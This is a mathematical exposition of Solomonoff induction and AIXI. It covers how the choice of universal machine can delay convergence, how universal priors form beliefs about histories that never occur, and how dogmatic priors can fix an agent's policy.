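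The K(l) term can matter. In the example of l ones followed by zeros, a program that reads the l ones can specify the source in a few bits by counting them, but the count identifies the source only if the switch is known to come next. M is not given that information, so it assigns the next 0 a probability of only about 2^(−K(l)), and the divergence at that step is about K(l) ln 2.

Chernov and colleagues therefore prove a second bound in which the description of μ may use the beginning of x but may not depend on where x ends. This bound replaces K(l) with the complexity of the rounded value of log₂[M(x)/μ(x)], which measures how untypical x is of μ. Suppose the source repeats a block of n zeros and a 1, where n is a typical number near 2^1000. After one block, the earlier bound exceeds 1,000 bits, but the new one is about 20 bits plus a constant. On a Martin-Löf random sequence, the untypicality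 stays bounded, so the extra term does not keep growing with l.

These bounds still can't be used to work out when the errors will occur, because K(μ|x) is incomputable and depends on the unknown source. They also don't guarantee that future errors will be small after every history. For any computable μ that gives every string positive probability, Chernov and colleagues construct a computable sequence on which the expected divergence at the next step is at least K(l)/3 minus a constant. This lower bound grows without limit, although μ gives that sequence probability 0.

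One conjecture is that the expected future divergence tends to 0 on Martin-Löf random sequences. This can't be true for every choice of M, because even the next-symbol error does not tend to 0 on the exceptional sequence that Hutter and Muchnik constructed.

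## How the choice of universal machine can delay convergence

All the error bounds depend on K(μ), and so on the reference machine. Infinitely many universal machines exist, and the theory does not specify which to use. On typical data from a computable source, the predictions converge whichever machine we choose. But the choice can add any finite number of errors and delay them until arbitrarily late in the sequence.

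### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines. Since V can imitate U, there is a fixed string of c bits after which V treats the rest of its input as a program for U. In 1964 Solomonoff called such strings "translation instructions", and a programmer would call this one an interpreter. Putting it in front of U's shortest program for μ gives a program for μ on V, so

K_V(μ) ≤ K_U(μ) + c

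The same holds with U and V exchanged, usually with a different constant. This result is called the *invariance theorem*. The *compiler constant* c depends on the two machines but not on μ.

If V is the reference machine, the total expected squared error is therefore at most

½ (K_U(μ) + c) ln 2

Each bit of c adds at most 0.35 to this total. For a source with no randomness, each bit allows one more wrong guess.

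*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects estimates of c. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, too few to matter much for the complexity of a text as long as *War and Peace*. Levin objected that complexity often appears in an exponent, as in the weights 2^(−K(ν)), where only a constant of a few tens of bits would be acceptable. John Tromp has described a 425-bit universal program in combinatory logic, a minimal programming language. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, because interpreters for languages like Pascal once fitted into a few kilobytes. A constant of 100,000 bits would add about 34,700 to the bound on total squared error, which would allow about 3.5 million more steps with an error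 above 0.1.

If we fix two machines first, the same constant bounds the difference between their complexity values for every sequence. Sterkenburg notes that the difference per symbol therefore goes to zero as a sequence grows. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. For example, a machine could print *War and Peace* whenever its first input bit is 1, and otherwise pass the remaining input to U. On this machine the novel has a complexity of 1 bit, and no other text's complexity rises by more than 1 bit. A machine that does nothing until it has read a million 0s gives every text a complexity of at least a million bits.

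### A universal prior that learns late

A larger bound need not mean more errors, but it is easy to build a machine for which it does. Let V begin by reading c bits. If they are all 0, V runs the reference machine on the rest of its input. Otherwise it treats the rest as coin flips and uses them to draw a sequence from a computable measure ρ. V is universal because c zeros give access to every program for the reference machine. Its prior is

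M′(x) = (1 − 2^(−c)) ρ(x) + 2^(−c) M(x)

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves the general fact behind this construction, that mixing any lower semicomputable semimeasure into a universal mixture gives another universal mixture, as long as the original mixture keeps a positive weight.

Suppose the true sequence is all 1s, and that M's probability for its beginnings soon settles at about 2^(−20). By the halving argument, M makes at most 20 wrong guesses. Now let c = 1,000, and let ρ always give the next 1 a probability of 0.49. The predictor M′ starts out following ρ almost entirely, so it guesses 0. Each 1 that arrives multiplies ρ's probability by 0.49, while M's hardly changes. After n symbols, the odds in favour of ρ over M are about

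2^1020 · 0.49ⁿ

M′ starts to guess correctly when these odds fall below 50 to 1, because at 50 to 1 it gives the next 1 a probability of (50 · 0.49 + 1)/51 = 1/2. The odds take 986 symbols to fall that far, so the first 986 guesses are wrong. Within another 16 symbols, the probability of a 1 rises above 0.999. The halving argument gives an upper bound of 1,020 wrong guesses, which is nearly tight.

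The bias towards ρ lasts until ρ has accumulated about 1,020 bits of log loss, after which M determines the predictions. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit, and only slightly more if ρ gave the correct symbol a probability just below 1/2. If ρ instead gave each 1 a probability of 0.01, it would lose 6.6 bits per symbol, and M′ would make only 154 wrong guesses, though each with more confidence.

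### Postponing the errors

The loss allowed by the budget can be spread over time. For example, ρ can predict 1 with certainty except at chosen times. Between these times, neither ρ nor M incurs noticeable loss, so the odds between them stay the same. The predictor then appears to have converged, but it has learned nothing that would prevent the next error.

| Probability ρ gives to the next 1 | Wrong guesses by M′ | When they occur |
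|---|---|---|
| 0.49 at every step | 986 | Steps 1 to 986 |
| 0.01 at every step | 154 | Steps 1 to 154 |
| 0.49 at every billionth step, otherwise 1 | 986 | Every billionth step, up to step 986 billion |
| 2^(−900) at step one billion, otherwise 1 | 1 | Step one billion |

In the last row, M′ predicts 999,999,999 symbols correctly and then gives the wrong symbol a probability close to 1. Errors at simple time steps such as 2^1000 occur on every universal machine, but here the machine's designer chooses when the errors occur and how much probability M′ gives to the wrong symbol.

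The designer of each of these machines has to know the particular sequence it targets. But ρ can be any computable measure, so universality barely restricts a prior before any given date. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, acknowledge that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any fixed length.

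Other machines delay learning on every source. To make an agent indifferent between its actions, Leike and Hutter use a universal machine that has no program of m bits or fewer. They note that on such a machine the theory does not guarantee fewer than m errors, even for the simplest sequence.

Whether the errors occur depends on what the machine does with the extra bits. If it ignores the first m bits of its input, every program becomes m bits longer, and the error bound rises accordingly. But each old program now has 2^m versions, each with 2^(−m) of the old weight, so M and its predictions stay the same.

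Suppose instead that the machine uses those m bits as a key, and reverses the kth output symbol whenever the kth bit of the key is 1. The machine is still universal, since a key of m zeros leaves the output unchanged. But the random key makes all strings of the same length equally probable, up to length m, so the first m predictions are ties between 0 and 1. If the predictor guesses 0 in a tie, it gets the first m symbols wrong on any sequence that begins with m ones.

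### Where universal priors agree and where they never do

Any two universal priors dominate each other, so on every sequence their total log losses differ by at most a constant number of bits, and the difference per symbol tends to 0. If a computable measure μ generates the data, both priors converge to μ with μ-probability 1, and so to each other.

This leaves out some sequences of probability 0, and on some of these, the predictions of two universal priors can disagree forever. One explicit pair disagrees on the sequence α that Hutter and Muchnik constructed from M. The first prior in the pair is theirs, and at about a quarter of all steps it assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to the next bit being 0.

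The second prior gives a fair coin a weight of 8/9 and M a weight of 1/9. It is also universal, by Leike and Hutter's result on mixing. Because M never gives the first n symbols of α a probability above 2^(−n), the coin's share of the second prior never falls below 8/9, and the prior's probability for a 0 stays between 4/9 and 5/9. So the two priors differ by at least 1/9 at about a quarter of all steps, however long the sequence gets.

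The symbol at each of these steps is 0, so the first prior's loss is at least 0.26 bits lower than the second's each time. Their total losses stay within a constant of each other, so the first prior's loss must be higher at other steps by about the same amount in total.

Many pairs of universal predictors disagree forever on some sequence, and the constant in the invariance theorem doesn't prevent it. Sterkenburg states that every pair does, which is too strong. If we halve M's probability for every string that begins with 0, we get another universal prior whose predictions are identical to M's from the second symbol on.

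If we assume the source is computable, permanent disagreement is a minor problem, because such a source has probability zero of producing a sequence like α. Delay is more serious because it affects the simplest computable sequences.

### Looking for a natural machine

The claim that nobody would choose a machine like V needs an argument, as the philosopher Sven Neth explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. On a natural machine, "print 0 forever" has a shorter program than "print ten 0s, then 1s forever". On a machine with different basic operations, which Neth calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter. After ten 0s, the natural machine's prior may favour another 0, while the gruesome machine's prior may favour a 1. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far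 fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and which of these is simpler depends on the language.

Hutter responds by assuming that natural machines can imitate one another with short interpreters. This excludes V only if the interpreters must be short in both directions. A natural machine can imitate V with a short interpreter, because V's rule takes few bits to describe, but V needs c bits to imitate the natural machine.

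Even this condition does not pick out the natural machines, because machines can have short interpreters for each other and still be heavily biased. Suppose two machines like V each imitate the other if the first input bit is 0, and otherwise still need c zeros to reach the reference machine. Each then has a 1-bit interpreter for the other, but both have the same large bias.

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to derive weights for universal computers from how easily they imitate one another. Feeding a universal computer a random bit leaves it in a new state, from which it may behave like a different computer. Repeating this produces a random walk through the universal computers that the first one can imitate. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning long-run probabilities of being at each computer, these would be natural weights. A computer that many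 others imitate easily would receive more weight than an odd one.

But Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. There is a sequence of universal computers in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can move along the sequence and never return. Müller argues that any other attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine will have a similar ambiguity.

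Researchers could also agree on a machine. Levin proposed one in the 1970s, for which he expected constants of at most a few hundred bits and perhaps only tens. Gregory Chaitin later based one on the programming language LISP. Bauwens and colleagues report that other researchers seem to have made no real use of either. Agreeing on a machine would make numbers comparable and prevent anyone from choosing the machine after seeing the data, but it wouldn't show that the machine's predictions are good. As Sterkenburg observes, arguments for a particular machine look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which a universal method was supposed to make unnecessary.

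*Realism about the external world* (2026) avoids choosing a universal machine by counting as predictions only statements that hold for every universal machine. For example, the probability of another 1 tends to 1 as a run of 1s gets longer. This removes the arbitrariness but rules out nearly every prediction one would want at a given time. After any fixed number of 1s, for instance, some universal machine makes a 0 more probable than another 1.

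### Averaging over machines

If no machine is privileged, a Bayesian might average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each universal machine a weight and adds up their priors:

P(x) = Σ H(U) M_U(x)

Here H(U) is the weight of machine U. Young proves that the priors obtainable this way are exactly the ordinary universal priors.

Any average over machines is a universal mixture, because an average of averages is itself an average. Conversely, any universal mixture ξ contains a given average over machines, c, as one of its components. Young removes a little of the weight on c from ξ, which leaves another universal mixture, ξ′, and ξ′ is the prior of some machine. Putting most of the weight on that machine and spreading the rest as in c gives ξ back.

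So averaging moves the arbitrary choice from the machine to the weights H. If H gives V a weight of 1 − 2^(−1000), most of the old delay returns. Young accepts that the method depends on H just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine.

The construction is more useful when there are many separate sequences from the same source. Machines that give the observed sequences high probability gain weight, and the updated average is again equivalent to the prior of some universal machine. Learning from a dataset therefore amounts to changing the reference machine. If the machine that generates the sequences starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), the total extra log loss is at most 1,000 bits. Over a million sequences, that averages at most 0.001 bits per sequence. Data can correct a bad choice of machine, but the extra loss incurred along the way still depends on the initial weights.

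### The machine as background information

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the prior is relative, but they tie it to the reasoner's background information. They give the universal machine an extra input tape, q, that holds all of this information, such as programming languages, datasets and scientific knowledge. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that a random program prints x when it can read q. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program that uses Python has to include only the interpreter's address, not its full text. This could reduce a compiler constant of 100,000 bits to a few dozen.

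Their main theorem compares this predictor with any other predictor, whose code is p. On every string x, the extra log loss of M^q is at most

log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)]

plus a constant, where M^(p,q) can read both p and q. The logarithm measures how many bits the code p saves in predicting x for someone who already has q. A competitor can therefore win by a large margin only if its code contains information about the data that the reasoner lacks.

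This bound can be much better than one based on the length of p. For example, if the competitor is a randomised algorithm whose code includes a million random bits, its complexity is at least about a million bits, which makes the usual regret bound useless over short sequences. But the random bits contain no information about x, so the new bound can still be small.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that there is no need to worry about having the wrong universal computer, since a reasoner with access to a better one could include it in q. This works for ordinary differences between programming languages, but not for V. If the machine follows ρ unless its input begins with 1,000 zeros, a program must include those zeros before it can use q, and the constant in the theorem is about 1,000 bits. The paper notes that a suitable choice of machine makes all its constants small, but that again relies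 on choosing the machine well. The proposal does reduce the demands on that choice, because the machine only has to be good at looking things up, and what the reasoner knows is a matter of fact, not a convention.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction can also accept that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and reply that it stops mattering as predictions converge. But they also rely on computable approximations, and Neth's dilemma is that these approximations need not converge to each other.

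By Putnam's construction, every computable probability measure p gives probability 0 to some computable sequence D. A second approximation, p′, may give D a positive probability. Then p′ is not absolutely continuous with respect to p, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply.

Neth's example uses a fair coin, for which one such sequence is all 0s. Suppose p is the coin and p′ puts half its weight on "always 0" and half on the coin. As 0s accumulate, the probability that they will continue forever tends to 1 under p′ but stays at 0 under p. A theorem of Nielsen and Stewart shows that whenever absolute continuity fails, p′ gives positive probability to the event that the total variation distance between the two tends to 1, meaning that they approach complete disagreement as their shared evidence grows.

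The two approximations may come from different universal machines, or from different ways of approximating the same one. So even with a convincing argument for a natural machine, someone would still have to choose how to approximate it, and the data might never correct a bad choice.

Accepting only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to each other would mean that they all give probability 0 to the same computable sequences, which assumes more about the world than that it is computable.

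Neth also considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for calculating, and that the reasoner's real beliefs are the incomputable ones. Neth doubts that a reasoner could have incomputable beliefs, because a physical agent can probably only represent and act on a computable prior.

Sterkenburg adds that we learn very little about a method by calling it an approximation to Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which only that predictor falls within the approximation's limits on program length and running time.

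The dilemma is less damaging if we accept a narrower guarantee. If two computable predictors both dominate every source in some smaller class, such as a list of sources that run within a fixed time limit, their predictions converge to each other on data from any source in that class.

Even then, approximation makes the choice of machine more costly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the universal mixture itself, is at most η bits above the mixture's own. On a particular source μ, the bound on total squared error is then proportional to

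K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ)

and Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources some such predictor does this badly, up to a constant factor. For a computable predictor, η can be finite only up to a fixed number of steps. Over an infinite future it is infinite, because the mixture gives positive probability to the sequence D and the predictor gives it none.

The exponential term arises because bad predictions after an improbable beginning add little to the expected loss. Suppose the mixture gives the first part of some simple sequence a probability of 2^(−40). An approximation could predict exactly as the mixture does, except that after this beginning it assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol for the next N steps along the sequence. This adds at most N · 2^(−40) bits to its expected loss. With η = 0.01, N can be about 11 billion. The approximation's average performance would barely change, but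 on that one sequence it would predict no better than chance for 11 billion steps.

Averaged over sources according to the same prior, the extra squared error is at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 in this example. But if the sources follow the prior of a different universal machine, the bound on the average extra error grows to the order of

c + 4^c · η

where c now bounds the difference between the two machines' complexities in both directions. For the exact predictor η is 0, and a constant of 20 bits costs only about 20. For an approximation, the same 20 bits multiply η by about a trillion.

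## Beliefs about histories that never occur

The delays caused by a badly chosen machine end once enough data arrive. But a universal prior also assigns probabilities to what follows histories that never occur, and no data arrive to correct these probabilities. Two universal priors can make identical predictions on the actual sequence forever and still disagree almost completely about what follows a symbol that never appears.

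### Off-sequence symbols and off-sequence histories

A history is *on-sequence* if the observed sequence begins with it, and *off-sequence* otherwise. If the sequence is 1111…, then 111 is on-sequence and 1110 is off-sequence.

Some papers use "off-sequence" differently. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls a symbol off-sequence if it differs from the true next symbol. If the true sequence begins 1111, the 0 in M(0|111) is off-sequence in this sense, although the history 111 does occur. The convergence theorems cover this case. M's probabilities for the possible next symbols add up to at most 1, so if its probability for the right symbol tends to 1, its probability for every wrong symbol tends to 0 at least as fast.

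Hutter needs the distinction for a different predictor, which uses only the shortest program's contribution instead of M's sum over programs. The values this predictor gives to the possible next symbols can add up to more than 1, so high values for the right symbols are weak evidence that it predicts well. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*, an earlier version of Hutter's paper, points out that a predictor could get such high values trivially by giving every symbol the value 1.

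The theorems do not cover predictions made after a history that has probability 0 under the true source. For example, a source that emits only 1s gives the history 1110 probability 0. Its own prediction after 1110 would be 0/0, so there is no true probability for M(1|1110) to converge to.

### Identical predictions, opposite beliefs

Leike and Hutter's result on mixing makes it easy to build a universal prior with almost any belief about such histories. Suppose the true sequence is all 1s. Take a universal mixture ξ and any computable measure τ, and let ρ agree with ξ up to and including the first 0, then follow τ:

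ρ(1ⁿ) = ξ(1ⁿ) and ρ(1ⁿ0z) = ξ(1ⁿ0) τ(z)

Since we can approximate ξ from below and compute τ, ρ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. By the Leike and Hutter result, the mixture

ξ′ = (1 − δ)ρ + δξ

is therefore universal for any rational δ between 0 and 1, and so is the prior of some universal machine.

On the true sequence, ξ′(1ⁿ) = ξ(1ⁿ) and ξ′(1ⁿ0) = ξ(1ⁿ0), so the two priors give the same probability to a 0 at every step, forever. After a 0, however,

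ξ′(z|1ⁿ0) = (1 − δ)τ(z) + δ ξ(z|1ⁿ0)

If δ is 1/1,024, ξ′ gives τ a weight above 99.9%. This weight does not depend on n, so even a trillion 1s would not change it. Two priors built this way, one with "0s forever" as τ and the other with "1s forever", agree on every prediction that the data will ever test. But after a 0, the first puts the probability that the next bit is 1 below 0.001, and the second puts it above 0.999.

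Strong merging does not prevent this, because it concerns differences between probabilities, not their ratios. Suppose that after n 1s both priors give the next 0 a probability of one in a million. Their probabilities for "a 0 and then a 1" then differ by less than one in a million, and this difference shrinks to zero as the 1s continue. But to find the probability of a 1 given a 0, we divide by the probability of the 0, which scales the difference back up to the priors' full disagreement about what follows the 0.

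A small change to the reference machine gives a machine V that first reads ten bits. If they are all 0, V runs the reference machine on the rest of its input. Otherwise V runs the reference machine only until it prints a 0, then uses further coin flips to draw a continuation from τ. V can imitate the reference machine with ten extra bits, and if τ is simple, the reference machine can imitate V with a short interpreter, so even requiring short interpreters in both directions would not exclude V. Ten bits add at most ten wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence, but they can produce near-certainty about an arbitrary continuation after a 0.

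The 0 never appears in the true sequence, but if it did, this belief would not last long. If τ is "0s forever", a single 1 after the 0 would refute it, and ξ′ would then predict exactly as ξ does. Whatever the continuation, ξ′ loses at most ten bits more than ξ.

### What every universal prior believes after a surprise

Some facts about off-sequence histories hold for every reference machine. Consider a source that emits n ones and a 0 and then follows a computable measure τ. Its complexity is at most K(n) + K(τ) plus a constant, so by dominance M(1ⁿ0z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)−K(τ)) τ(z). And M(1ⁿ0) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). When we divide, K(n) cancels:

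M(z|1ⁿ0) ≥ c · 2^(−K(τ)) τ(z)

The positive constant c depends on the machine but not on n, z or τ. So after the first 0, every computable continuation keeps at least a fixed share of M's probability, however long the run of 1s was. A program that prints its first 0 after exactly n ones has to specify n, which takes about K(n) bits. It can then print any computable continuation, but needs extra bits to describe τ.

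In *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, Leike and Hutter use the same reasoning to prove a result about ravens. If a computable sequence of observations contains no non-black ravens but infinitely many objects of other kinds, such as green apples, M's probability for "all ravens are black" tends to 1. Leike and Hutter show that if M is instead conditioned on a black raven at a step where the next object is actually an apple, the resulting probability is below 1 by at least a fixed amount, which is the same for all such steps. At late steps, therefore, the imaginary black raven would lower M's probability that all ravens are black.

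They illustrate this with a universal prior built as a mixture. It gives probability 1/2 to an endless series of non-black objects that are not ravens, 1/4 to an endless series of black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The small remaining weight, ε, goes to M. Under this prior, the probability that all ravens are black starts at 75% or more. If ε is 0.01, seeing one black raven lowers it to at most 53%.

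### Rare histories in noisy data

A source such as a fair coin gives every finite history positive probability, so its prediction is defined after each one. For a source of 1,000 bits, applying dominance again after a one-in-a-million history bounds the expected future divergence at about 707. This limits how long the errors can last, but the first error can still be very large. With a divergence of 707 at one step, ξ could give a probability of about 2^(−2,000) to a symbol whose true probability is 1/2.

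The mixing construction works here too. Let the source be a fair coin and let x be an opening run of twenty 1s, which has a probability of about one in a million. Let ρ agree with ξ, except that after x it predicts a 1 with probability 0.9 at every step. Set δ to 2^(−1,000). If the sequence does not begin with x, ξ′ predicts exactly as ξ does. If it does, ξ′ follows ρ until ρ has lost about 1,000 bits more than ξ, which takes roughly 1,400 tosses. Averaged over all sequences, this adds less than 0.001 to the total expected divergence, so the average barely constrains how ξ′ behaves after x.

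Large errors after rare histories do not always mean that the prior is at fault. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) builds the computable sequence on which M's divergence from μ grows without limit by finding, at each step, a symbol to which μ gives a probability above 0.48 and writing the other one. As M learns this sequence, it gives less and less probability to the symbols that are likely under μ.

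For a fair coin, the sequence can be all 1s. After n 1s, M assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) to the next bit being 0, when the correct value is 1/2. M is wrong only because something very improbable has happened. After a thousand 1s in a row, few people would still believe that the coin was fair either.

### Observing, forcing and imagining a symbol

All the convergence theorems concern *conditioning*, which means predicting what comes next after observing a symbol. These predictions may not hold if someone *intervenes* and forces that symbol to appear. Conditioning also doesn't answer the *counterfactual* question of what would have followed if that symbol had appeared instead of the actual one.

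Laplace's rule shows the difference, because two different processes produce exactly its probabilities. One is a coin whose bias someone picks uniformly between 0 and 1 before the first toss. The other is an urn that starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. At each step someone draws a ball at random, records its mark, and puts it back along with another ball of the same mark. After n draws, of which n₁ were 1s, n₁ + 1 of the urn's n + 2 balls are marked 1, so the next draw is a 1 with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule.

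The coin's first toss is evidence about its bias but doesn't affect the second toss, whereas the urn's first draw changes what is in the urn.

| Probability that the second symbol is 1 | Coin | Urn |
|---|---|---|
| After observing a 0 first | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After someone forces the first symbol to be 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| If the first symbol had been 0, when in fact both were 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

For the last row, suppose a random number between 0 and 1 decides each step, giving a 1 if it is below the current chance of a 1. Both symbols were 1, so the urn's second number was below 2/3. If the first ball had been a 0, the second would have been a 1 only if that same number was also below 1/3, which has probability 1/2. The coin's second toss doesn't depend on the first, so it would still have been a 1.

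The coin and the urn give every string the same probability, so they define the same measure μ. Even someone who knew μ exactly could fill in only the first row. M's convergence to μ therefore can't determine the other two rows.

We could try to define an intervention on the reference machine as overwriting a symbol on its output tape. Programs can't read that tape, so the change would not affect what they print next. If we overwrote the next symbol with a 0 after a long run of 1s, nearly all of M's weight would still be on programs that go on printing 1s, whereas conditioning on a 0 would discard those programs.

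Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* instead treats actions as inputs to an environment, which returns probabilities for what the agent observes next. The actions themselves have no probabilities, and Leike and Hutter stress that the probabilities of observations are not conditional probabilities. This lets one at least state what an intervention would lead to, although a version of the mixing construction applies to actions that an agent never takes.

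### Beliefs about hidden causes

The coin and the urn are also competing explanations of the data. They have different positions in the mixture ξ's list of semimeasures, each with its own weight. Every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If specifying the coin's position takes 30 bits and the urn's takes 35, the coin remains 32 times as probable as the urn, however much data arrives. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the urn remains 32 times as probable as the coin.

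Lévy's theorem and dominance imply that M's probability for any statement about the contents of its program tape converges with μ-probability 1. But the limit depends on the machine, so people who use different universal priors may settle on different hidden causes while agreeing about every observation.

Agreement about observations sometimes does force agreement about something hidden. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about data that come in two parts. Each agent explains the data with a hidden variable that makes the two parts independent once its value is known, as a coin's bias does for two batches of tosses. If the value of Alice's variable can also be worked out from either part alone, then her variable must be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob uses. The two parts are independent given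 Bob's variable, so anything that can be worked out from either part alone must be determined by it.

No weaker condition on Alice's variable gives this guarantee. Bob could use either part of the data as his hidden variable, because the two parts are trivially independent given either one. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's variable must be a function of each part alone.

The result also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a coin with a uniformly distributed bias is tossed in two batches of 1,000, and the same symbol is in the majority in both batches about 98% of the time. Any hidden variable that makes the batches independent must therefore nearly determine the majority symbol, as the contents of the urn after 1,000 draws do. So someone who believes in the coin and someone who believes in the urn will share the idea of a more common symbol, but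 they can still disagree about whether forcing one outcome would change the next. Wentworth and Lorell add that some data have no hidden variable that meets both conditions, even approximately.

### Whether simplicity fills the gap

Someone who relies on M can reply that priors like ξ′ are contrived, and that a prior favouring short programs will generalise sensibly to histories that never occur. This reply has some merit. A short program for the observed orbits of the planets probably contains a law of motion, and the shortest way to describe other orbits is to reuse that law with different starting positions. A program with one law for the observed orbits and another for all others would be longer.

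The same goes for a 0 after a long run of 1s. Suppose that a program that specifies when the 0 comes needs 5 more bits to return to 1s afterwards, or 50 more bits to switch to the digits of π. Comparing just these two programs, the odds in favour of a return to 1s are 2^45 to 1.

Background knowledge may help too. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter concedes that M's predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, but argues that they depend less on the choice among "reasonable" machines if we put all our scientific knowledge in front of the sequence. The argument needs the restriction to "reasonable" machines because the mixing construction works on any computable sequence, including one that begins with all that knowledge. Let ρ follow ξ along the whole of such a sequence and switch to τ after the first departure from it. The resulting prior learns all the science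 in the sequence, but its beliefs about what follows the departure are still arbitrary.

For off-sequence histories, good predictions would have to come almost entirely from the preference for simplicity, since ξ and ξ′ both have dominance and still disagree. That preference may give good predictions on an ordinary machine, but no convergence theorem shows that it does. If τ is the digits of π, the ten-bit change to the machine turns odds of 2^45 to 1 in favour of a return to 1s into odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of π.

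## What an agent believes about actions it does not take

A predictor's beliefs about histories that never occur do not affect its predictions for the actual sequence. But to choose an action, an agent has to compare what would follow from each option, including those it rejects. A mistaken belief about an action can keep the agent from ever taking it, and so from discovering the mistake.

### Actions, percepts and value

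At each step, an agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment then returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A history h lists all the actions and percepts so far. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing the next action after any history.

An environment ν gives probabilities to percepts but not to actions. Write ν(e‖a) for the probability that it returns the percepts e if the agent takes the actions a. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. As before, the class contains everything that an algorithm can approximate from below, including semimeasures. The universal mixture is now an average over environments:

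ξ(e‖a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e‖a)

Percepts change the weights of the environments, but the agent's own actions do not.

The *value* of a policy π in ν after a history h is its expected discounted reward,

V_ν(π|h) = (1 − γ) E(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after h, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten rewards of 1 followed by nothing are worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

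AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the policy with the highest value in ξ. After each history it takes the action a that maximises

Σ ξ(e|ha) [(1 − γ)r + γ V*_ξ(hae)]

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, r is the reward in e, and V* is the highest value that any policy achieves. So AIXI plans perfectly, given its beliefs. Like M, it is incomputable.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

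When an agent follows π in the true environment μ, the probability of a history is μ(e‖a) times the probability that π takes those actions given the percepts. Replacing μ with ξ changes only the first factor, so the new probability divided by the old one is ξ(e‖a)/μ(e‖a), which is at least w(μ) by dominance.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem now applies to whole histories, if we again use an end marker to account for lost probability. With probability 1, the total variation distance D between the two distributions over futures tends to 0. The policy's probabilities cancel, so the policy need not be computable, which matters because AIXI isn't computable.

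The last step is to get from probabilities to values. The discounted reward R lies between 0 and 1, so its expected value is the average, over all thresholds c from 0 to 1, of the probability that R exceeds c. "R exceeds c" is an event about the future, so ξ and μ differ by at most D on its probability, whatever c is. Hence

|V_ξ(π|h) − V_μ(π|h)| ≤ D

and the left-hand side tends to 0 as well. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the same bound. This is *on-policy value convergence*: the agent learns what its own policy is worth. With a fixed discount factor, weak merging would be enough, because distant rewards hardly count. At γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.001 to the value.

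The result does not extend to a policy that would act differently. For example, an agent might have a choice of two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2, and the right lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. While the agent pulls the left lever, both hypotheses about the right lever predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights stays the same, as with the coin and the urn.

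When a sequence's source gives a history probability 0, there is no true prediction of what follows it. An environment, however, specifies what would follow every action, so the agent's beliefs about the right lever can be false, and on-policy convergence does not correct them.

A Bayesian agent will pay to find out, but only up to a point. If p is the probability that right pays 1, trying it once and returning to left if it fails is worth p + (1 − p)γ/2. This exceeds 1/2 only if

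p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

which is 1/11 for γ = 0.9. An agent that starts with p = 0.05 will therefore pull left forever. If right in fact pays 1, it gets half of what it could have had at every step, while predicting every reward correctly.

### The dogmatic prior

In this example, the agent loses at most one reward by trying the action. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI expects to lose all future reward if it departs from a chosen policy π. Such a prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable π.

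Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent's actions agree with π. After the first action that π would not have taken, ν gives a fixed observation and a reward of 0 forever. Since π is computable and an algorithm can approximate ξ from below, ν belongs to the class. By the mixing result, for any small rational ε,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is a universal mixture too. The weights ½ and ε/2 add up to less than 1, which the definition allows.

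Take any history h in which the agent has followed π. Along it, ν and ξ give the percepts the same probability, so ν's posterior weight is

½ξ(h) / [½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε)

The probability of the history cancels, so this weight is the same at the start and after a trillion steps. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), stays on ξ.

The value of a policy in ξ′ is the average of its values in ν and ξ, with these posterior weights. If the agent keeps following π, ν and ξ give the same probabilities for what follows, so the value of continuing is V_ξ(π|h). If it deviates, it gets no further reward in ν and its value in ξ is at most 1, so the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). Whenever V_ξ(π|h) exceeds ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

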